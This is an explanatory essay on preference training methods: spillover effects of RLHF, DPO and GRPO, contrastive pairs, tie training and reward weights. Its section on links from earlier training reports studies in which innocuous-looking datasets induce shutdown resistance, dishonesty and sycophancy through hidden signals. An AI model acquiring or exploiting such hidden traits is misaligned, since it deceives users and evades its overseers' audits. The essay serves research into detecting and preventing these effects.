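Ordinary preference training also changes attributes that it doesn't obviously target. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and tested each one before training, after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and after PPO or DPO.

On average, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 25%. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of both changes. Leaks of private information rose by 12%, mainly during PPO and DPO. The models became better at recognising immoral actions, missing 57% before training and about 40% afterwards.

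Li and colleagues did not measure how often paired responses differed in bias, truthfulness or privacy, so the changes may reflect what raters rewarded. The bias result has another possible explanation, which Li and colleagues suggest themselves. The test asks a model whether it agrees with a stereotype, so a general tendency to agree with users would raise the score without any change in how the model treats the groups concerned.

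Unplanned changes can also be improvements. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested OLMo-2 7B for several ways advice can lose sight of the user's goal. One of these failures occurred in 52.3% of cases both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but in only 13.8% after DPO. Again, the DPO pairs may have rewarded this change directly. Comparing a model before and after training can't distinguish spillover from directly rewarded changes unless someone has also audited the pairs.

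### Links from earlier training

An attribute can be absent from both the fine-tuning data and a model's behaviour and still appear later. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained two models on a mix of ordinary web text and documents about fictional characters. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships.

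Training on these documents alone left both behaviours at or near zero. After the team fine-tuned the models to explain science like a rubber duck, the models began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three characters and both models, the untargeted behaviour rose from 0% to between 23% and 93% of test responses. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on models that hadn't trained on the documents.

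The links were fairly specific. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on similar behaviours that the documents didn't mention, such as explaining science like an ordinary teacher, produced the untargeted behaviour at most 10% of the time. The links could also form chains. When other documents paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, the rubber-duck training made the model recommend whisky in 64% of test responses, though no document linked whisky to rubber ducks.

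The ideal KL-penalised solution would rule out such effects, but supervised fine-tuning doesn't follow it. The researchers also planted these links. Ordinary training text may contain similar links, but the experiment doesn't show how many or how strong they are.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for ordinary-looking fine-tuning datasets that change unrelated behaviour. They found 6,575 across eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, and most had about 150 examples. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested. In 63% of trials, machine learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that a dataset caused, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model.

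The search selected for surprising effects, so the number of datasets is weak evidence of how common such effects are in ordinary training. Many effects were modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training. But Ye and colleagues cite a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, that was made more dishonest by data meant to teach it business skills.

Preference pairs can have hidden effects of this kind too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selects pairs with the score

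w = [log p(y_c | x, s) − log p(y_r | x, s)] − [log p(y_c | x) − log p(y_r | x)]

Here s is a system prompt that describes a trait, such as extreme sycophancy. A high w means that the prompt makes a model favour the chosen response more than it otherwise would. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, yet training on them with DPO strengthens the trait, even in different models. An attribute that seems constant to a reader may therefore vary slightly but consistently, in a way that a model can learn and that an audit based on visible traits would miss.

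### Reinforcement learning that changes little else

The best evidence of stability comes from on-policy reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, chemistry or tool use, then tested it on six other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. With GRPO, accuracy on the new task rose and the other scores barely changed, even without an explicit KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with much larger drops on the other benchmarks.

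They attribute the difference to where the training responses come from. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in prose 30% of the time, correctly in bullet points 10% of the time, and incorrectly the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning reweights the model's own answers, so it can reach full accuracy while keeping roughly the same three-to-one mix of prose to bullet points, at a KL divergence of about 0.9 from the original model. Fine-tuning only on correct bullet-point answers would also reach full accuracy, but it would eliminate the prose answers and result in a divergence of about 2.3.

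In their experiments, the KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across language models. In a small image-classification task, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot less than reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original model therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. But distance doesn't fully explain forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that some models had forgotten much more than others whose outputs had drifted equally far by another measure. The paper's reinforcement learning run lost only 0.2 percentage points on average, though it gained only 2.4 points on its target task.

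Safety can be stable too. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on maths or code with checkable rewards kept or improved their safety on five sets of harmful prompts. They also derive a worst-case bound on how much the ideal policy's safety can change, but it is too loose to be very reassuring. In the earlier example of warnings about bystanders, with β = 0.5, the bound allows a change of 76 percentage points, while the actual change was 15.

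A stable average can also hide losses on individual prompts. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected successful answers from GRPO runs without a KL penalty, then fine-tuned new copies of the starting models on them, either in their original order or shuffled. On maths, one model ended an average of 7.9 points below its best performance on each problem when the answers were in their original order, and 3.6 points below when they were shuffled.

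The order matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, so training stops reinforcing a problem once the model has mastered it. Mixing earlier successes back into training reduced the losses. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that models trained with reinforcement learning also forget when they learn several tasks in sequence.

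### How well is an ignored attribute anchored?

Shenfeld et al. and Hunter et al. both used GRPO without a KL penalty, but only Hunter et al. found widespread side effects. The different rewards may explain part of this. Whether a maths answer is correct has little to do with how a model treats people, whereas a high score for one personality trait probably goes with changes in several others. The teams also measured different things. A model can answer multiple-choice questions as well as before and still become colder in conversation, so benchmarks of knowledge and skill would miss many of the attributes that preference data hold constant.

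A reward model trained on chat preferences is probably closer to a trait score than to a maths checker, because it rewards tone, detail and apparent confidence. Training against it should therefore have larger side effects than training on maths, even with the same algorithm. A KL penalty should reduce these side effects on prompts like those in training. DPO on pairs of similar responses constrains the model less, as the refusal experiments show, and supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the source of its examples. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on neutral answers from Qwen3-8B, its traits shifted closely in line with Qwen's.

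In the spillover study, runs that moved the target further also tended to move other traits further, with a rank correlation of 0.45. A developer can limit these side effects by stopping training earlier or raising β, but will also gain less of what the reward measures.

Attributes acquired late in training may be the easiest to lose, since Qwen3.5-9B drifted back towards its base version. Further training on something unrelated could weaken a habit, such as considering the neighbour, that came only from a recent round of fine-tuning, but might strengthen one that was already common in the base model.

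## Can response pairs built to differ in a chosen attribute supply the missing signal?

If both responses in every pair ignore the neighbour, a developer can write new pairs in which one response considers the neighbour. Such contrastive pairs can teach a model a trait that its other training data never rewarded. But the two responses often differ in unintended ways too, and most pairs show only which response is better, not how much weight the attribute should get relative to helpfulness.

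### Opposite prompts to one model

One way to get a contrast is to ask the same model for opposite things. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, added a short note to two copies of each prompt, one asking for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one. An early LLaMA model answered both, and the method always marked the answer to the harmless request as chosen, so nobody had to judge the pair. The team then trained a reward model on these pairs and a policy on the reward model's scores.

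In one of their conversations, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. Two ordinary samples went along with this, so the risk to the other person hardly varied between them. Opposite prompts produced one answer that warned the claim was probably false and could seriously affect the person's life, and another that urged the user to go ahead.

The team compared this method with ordinary AI feedback, in which a model judges two samples from the same prompt. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, human raters clearly preferred the policy trained on opposite prompts. On an eight-point scale, it scored 5.62 against 3.38 for harmlessness and 5.88 against 3.12 for helpfulness. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the advantage shrank to 4.71 against 4.29 for harmlessness and 4.51 against 4.49 for helpfulness.

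The smaller model was better at writing contrasting responses than at telling them apart. When it relabelled the pairs, GPT-4 judged the resulting policy less harmless than the one trained on the original, automatic labels in 86% of comparisons. When the larger model did the relabelling, the figure was only 55%. Today's models are much better judges, so automatic labels are less necessary.

Yang and colleagues advise making the two prompts as similar as possible, so that the answers differ in little besides the chosen attribute. This helps, but a model asked to be harmful may also become ruder or briefer.

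### Revising a single answer

Editing an existing answer gives more control. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts, then asked GPT-4-turbo to improve each answer while changing as little as possible. In this method, called CLAIR, the revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

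For comparison, the team paired Llama's answers with fresh answers by GPT-4-turbo. These chosen responses came from the same strong model but differed from the rejected ones in many more ways. A third dataset contained pairs of samples from Llama, with GPT-4-turbo picking the better one in each pair. The table shows the largest change across 18 checkpoints in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions.

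| Chosen response / rejected response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision / Llama's original | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer / Llama's answer | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| Better / worse of two Llama samples | +4.00 | +4.65 |

Revisions worked far better than fresh answers from the same strong model, which suggests that irrelevant differences did the damage. But the revisions were the best dataset only with APO-zero, a variant of DPO with the loss

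L = −σ(r_c) + σ(r_r)

Here r_c and r_r are the scores that DPO implies for the chosen and rejected responses. The two terms separately raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's, whereas DPO controls only the difference. This may matter more for minimal revisions, because Razin and colleagues found that DPO on similar responses can make both less likely. The result also depends on the test, since on a later version of the benchmark DPO gained 5.05 points from the revisions and 5.20 from pairs of Llama samples.

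GPT-4-turbo was told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, so these pairs don't isolate one attribute. A developer could instead ask it to add the neighbour's side and change nothing else.

### Stronger over weaker, experts over models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, built contrasting pairs from two models in the same family. They used the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen responses and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as the rejected ones, without checking which answer was better. On average across 11 benchmarks, DPO on these pairs improved an 8-billion-parameter model about as much as the Tülu 3 recipe did. The Tülu 3 recipe was more expensive because it used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of judgements by GPT-4o.

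The chosen answers didn't have to be better than what the trained model could already write. In a preliminary test, Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' answers from a popular preference dataset. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. A contrastive pair about the neighbour could therefore work even if neither reply is very good.

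However, pairs from a larger and a smaller model vary in every way the two models differ, and if both models ignore the neighbour, the pairs don't vary in consideration. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports poor results from DPO on pairs from just two models. During training, accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses differed by about 27% between these pairs and pairs from a pool of models with a judge. The paper concludes that the two-model pairs contain other systematic differences, which the policy learns without improving.

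Experts can write the better response themselves. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had seven scholars spend about a year finding questions that models answered poorly by the standards of Islamic ethics, theology and law. The scholars wrote or approved about 2,800 answers for supervised fine-tuning. The team also paired such answers with model answers the scholars had rejected, producing about 5,400 preference pairs.

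Three senior members of the team then compared the trained models on 150 new questions, without knowing which model had written which answer. They favoured the model fine-tuned with the expert answers in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs as well produced a model they favoured over the previous one by 28.0% to 20.9%, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166).

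This is weak evidence against contrastive pairs in general. The expert pairs were under 3% of the preference data, and many of their chosen answers had already served as fine-tuning examples. The judges also rarely agreed on individual questions. Even the gain from fine-tuning is hard to interpret, because the average answer grew from 152 to 340 words, and longer answers won more often. An expert's answer and a model's answer differ in much more than the expert's values, so the pairs didn't isolate those values.

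### Adding a trait on purpose

In the experiment closest to filling a gap in preference data, Bhalla and colleagues took traits that a Llama model rarely or never showed and added them to the Dolci training data. The traits included cheerfulness, formality, avoiding conflict, overconfidence and mentioning goblins in unrelated answers. They first rewrote the responses to 5% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts to show a trait. Then, for 5% of the preference prompts, they generated a new pair in which the chosen response showed the same trait and the rejected response was neutral.

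The traits appeared in the trained models; goblins, for example, came up in half of the answers to one set of test prompts. The team had changed both stages of training, so that figure doesn't show what the pairs would have achieved alone. Bhalla and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data because they think it is almost impossible for preference training to teach a trait that the model hardly ever shows, at least without damaging other abilities.

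The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows why the starting rate matters. Suppose the reward model has learned to add 1.2 points to replies that consider the neighbour, and β is 0.25. Training that reaches this solution multiplies the odds of a considerate reply by about 120. If the reference model considers the neighbour in one reply in 10,000, the trained policy does so in about 1.2% of replies. If fine-tuning first raises the starting rate to 5%, the trained policy does so in about 86%.

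### A pair about the drums

To build a pair, a developer could take response A, with its log and draft letter, and have a human or model add one sentence: "Remember that your neighbour may have no other time to practise, so ask about different hours before you complain." The edited version is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one.

The edited reply is more considerate, but it is also 19 words longer and contains the phrase "Remember that". If an editor makes thousands of pairs this way, the three differences always occur together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights.

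Suppose that sum is 1.5 and each difference is coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A linear reward model trained from zero gives each difference a weight of 0.5. A reply with the extra sentence "Remember that persistence pays off with councils" gains 1.0 point, although the sentence does nothing for the neighbour. A reply that replaces existing text with a considerate remark, without the phrase or the extra length, gains only 0.5. Best-of-n sampling would pick the first reply.

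The editor can prevent some of this by adding an equally long but irrelevant sentence to the rejected reply, varying the wording and position of the considerate sentence, and sometimes using "Remember that" in the rejected reply. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest instructing the reviser not to increase length. But an editing model may introduce other patterns that nobody notices, and such patterns in preference pairs can change a trained model.

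### Ties between equally good responses

A developer can also add pairs that show what doesn't matter. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose training on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in irrelevant attributes. Each response in a tie is equally likely to get the "chosen" label. If m is the difference in score between the two, the average loss on a tie is

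L = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss is lowest when m = 0, so training pushes the model to score the two responses equally.

In the example, one kind of tie could use two replies that are identical except that one adds "Remember that councils can be slow to reply". In another kind, the added sentence could be just "Councils can be slow to reply". If neither sentence improves the reply, the second kind of tie pushes the weight on length to zero, and the first then pushes the weight on the phrase "Remember that" to zero. All 1.5 points then go to consideration.

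Ties are most useful when the model wrongly gives the two responses different scores, because the gradient is zero when the scores are equal. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on the original pairs first, then keep the ties with the largest score gaps under that model.

They tested this with a small Llama model on two tasks. In one, the model had to recommend the better of two hotels based on price, distance and star rating. Other details, such as the age of the building, tended to favour the better hotel in training but the worse one in the test. Test accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In the other task, the safe response usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties.

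Both tasks were artificial, so the team could build exact ties by swapping hotel details or deleting emojis. It is harder to be sure that two pieces of advice are equally good. In the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method, one reply concedes that ties can't make a model's judgement better than the best judgement available for making them. Mistaken ties can also do harm. If an editor treats a remark about the neighbour as padding and builds ties around it, training will push the weight on consideration towards zero.

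### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Ties require someone to list the irrelevant attributes. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by reusing responses from other prompts in the same dataset. For the question about drums, a response written for that question is preferred to one written for a question about tax forms, regardless of length or formatting. If neither response was written for the prompt, the pair is a tie. Rejected responses are then about as likely as preferred ones to be long, well formatted or full of stock phrases, so these attributes become less useful for predicting the label.

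Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and generated many more in this way. They kept those that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong or was too unsure about, for a total of 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with DPO on the new model's judgements wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

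The team also added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then inserted it at random into new responses. In best-of-n sampling, the ordinary reward model picked responses with the phrase more often than the new reward model did.

The ties contributed little here. Without them, the adjusted win rate was still 51.7%, so most of the improvement came from pairs in which only one response fitted the prompt.

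This method can't replace contrastive pairs about the neighbour, and it might weaken their effect. It treats any trait whose appeal doesn't depend on the prompt as irrelevant, and it could treat general kindness towards other people that way, as it does bold type. A remark about this drummer is less likely to be treated as irrelevant, because it only makes sense as a reply to this prompt.

Bhalla and colleagues tested another remedy, inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction after training. The model can then learn to show the trait in response to the instruction rather than as a general habit. In the experiment with added traits, this substantially reduced how often those traits appeared. For the drums, the instruction might be to use the phrase "Remember that" in replies.

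### Which is better, but not by how much

In RLCD, CLAIR, delta learning and the experiment with goblins, a fixed rule determines the label, such as "the revised response wins". A reward model can learn the sign of an attribute's weight from such labels, but not its size. Suppose two replies differ only in consideration, and the considerate one always wins. The loss on each pair is −log σ(w), where w is the weight on consideration. This loss is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.05 at w = 3 and 0.00005 at w = 10. It keeps falling as w grows, so no finite weight minimises it. The weight after training depends on the step size, the number of steps and any penalty on large weights, but not on how much people value consideration for neighbours.

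An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how far this can go. They trained a small Llama model on pairs of answers with different numbers of bold section headings:

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers have 3 | 6.1 |

The last row is a small, direct test of an attribute held constant, and training left that attribute almost unchanged. When trained on pairs in which three headings beat two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. It could learn from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were too many. Pairs in which the more considerate reply always wins could likewise produce a model that lectures every user about the neighbours.

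Human choices contain more information than those made by a fixed rule, because people don't always agree. If 77% of raters prefer the considerate version of an otherwise identical reply, considerateness has a weight of about 1.2, on the same scale as the draft letter's 0.9. But this comparison assumes that raters choose equally carefully in both kinds of pair. When two replies differ in a single sentence, that sentence stands out more than it would in ordinary reading, so the estimate may be too high.

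Pairs with a real trade-off measure the exchange rate more directly. In these, the considerate reply lacks something useful. Suppose the letter is worth 0.9 and the log 0.6, as before:

| What the considerate reply lacks | Raters who choose it, if consideration is worth 1.2 | If the considerate reply always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 100% |
| The letter | 57% | 100% |
| The letter and the log | 43% | 100% |

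In the middle column, consideration is worth more than the letter but less than the letter and the log together. The fixed rule in the last column instead implies that no amount of practical help can make up for leaving out the neighbour. Under a more careful rule, consideration could outweigh the letter alone but not the letter and the log together, which would put its weight between 0.9 and 1.5.

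Asking raters doesn't settle how much the neighbour should count relative to the user, because raters still judge from the user's side. If the developer sets that weight by rule, it depends on the developer's own judgement.

### Naming and combining attributes

Building pairs that differ in a chosen attribute requires someone to list the attributes first, so there will be a pair about the neighbour only if someone thinks of the neighbour. Delta learning doesn't need such a list, and negatively correlated sampling specifies only "diverse values", but both produce pairs that differ only in attributes that happen to vary across the generating models' responses.

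A long list of attributes also produces too many combinations to compare. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 2²⁰ profiles, or about a million. But if the effects simply add up, there are only 20 weights to estimate. In the best case, estimating one weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 pairs that differ only in that attribute, so all twenty would take 8,000. If each pair instead varied about half of the attributes independently, around 800 pairs could be enough in theory. In practice it would take more, because raters would overlook some differences and many choices would be lopsided.

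Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use additivity to get more information from each comparison. They ask people which features mattered to their choice and assume the rest didn't. In one example, a person prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and says that only the first feature mattered. The method swaps the second feature and adds a new pair in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). It learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary labels required, and a user study found no significant increase in effort. But if both replies ignore the neighbour, swapping that feature between them changes nothing, so the method can't recover an attribute held constant.

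An attribute's effect on preference can depend on other attributes or on the prompt. Peng and colleagues note that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounce separately. Consideration for other people matters a great deal when the prompt is about a quarrel over noise and hardly at all when it is about verb endings. Allowing each pair of the 20 attributes to interact adds 190 weights, and interactions with the type of prompt add others. A developer can keep the number manageable by testing only the interactions that seem plausible, but the weights for any that nobody suspects will stay at zero or at whatever the base model supplies.

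### Consequences an edit can't control

An editor can change only the text of a reply. The edited response A still contains the finished letter, so it may lead to the same complaint. The pair would then teach the model to write a considerate sentence that doesn't help the neighbour.

To reward the outcome, the developer has to find out which changes to the text affect it. The developer could estimate this with hindsight simulation or a trial. In a trial, some users might get the letter straight away, while others get a suggestion to talk first, with the letter available on request. A month later, the developer would ask everyone what they did. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second had made a formal complaint, about 300 users per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The developer could then build pairs around a change known to reduce complaints.
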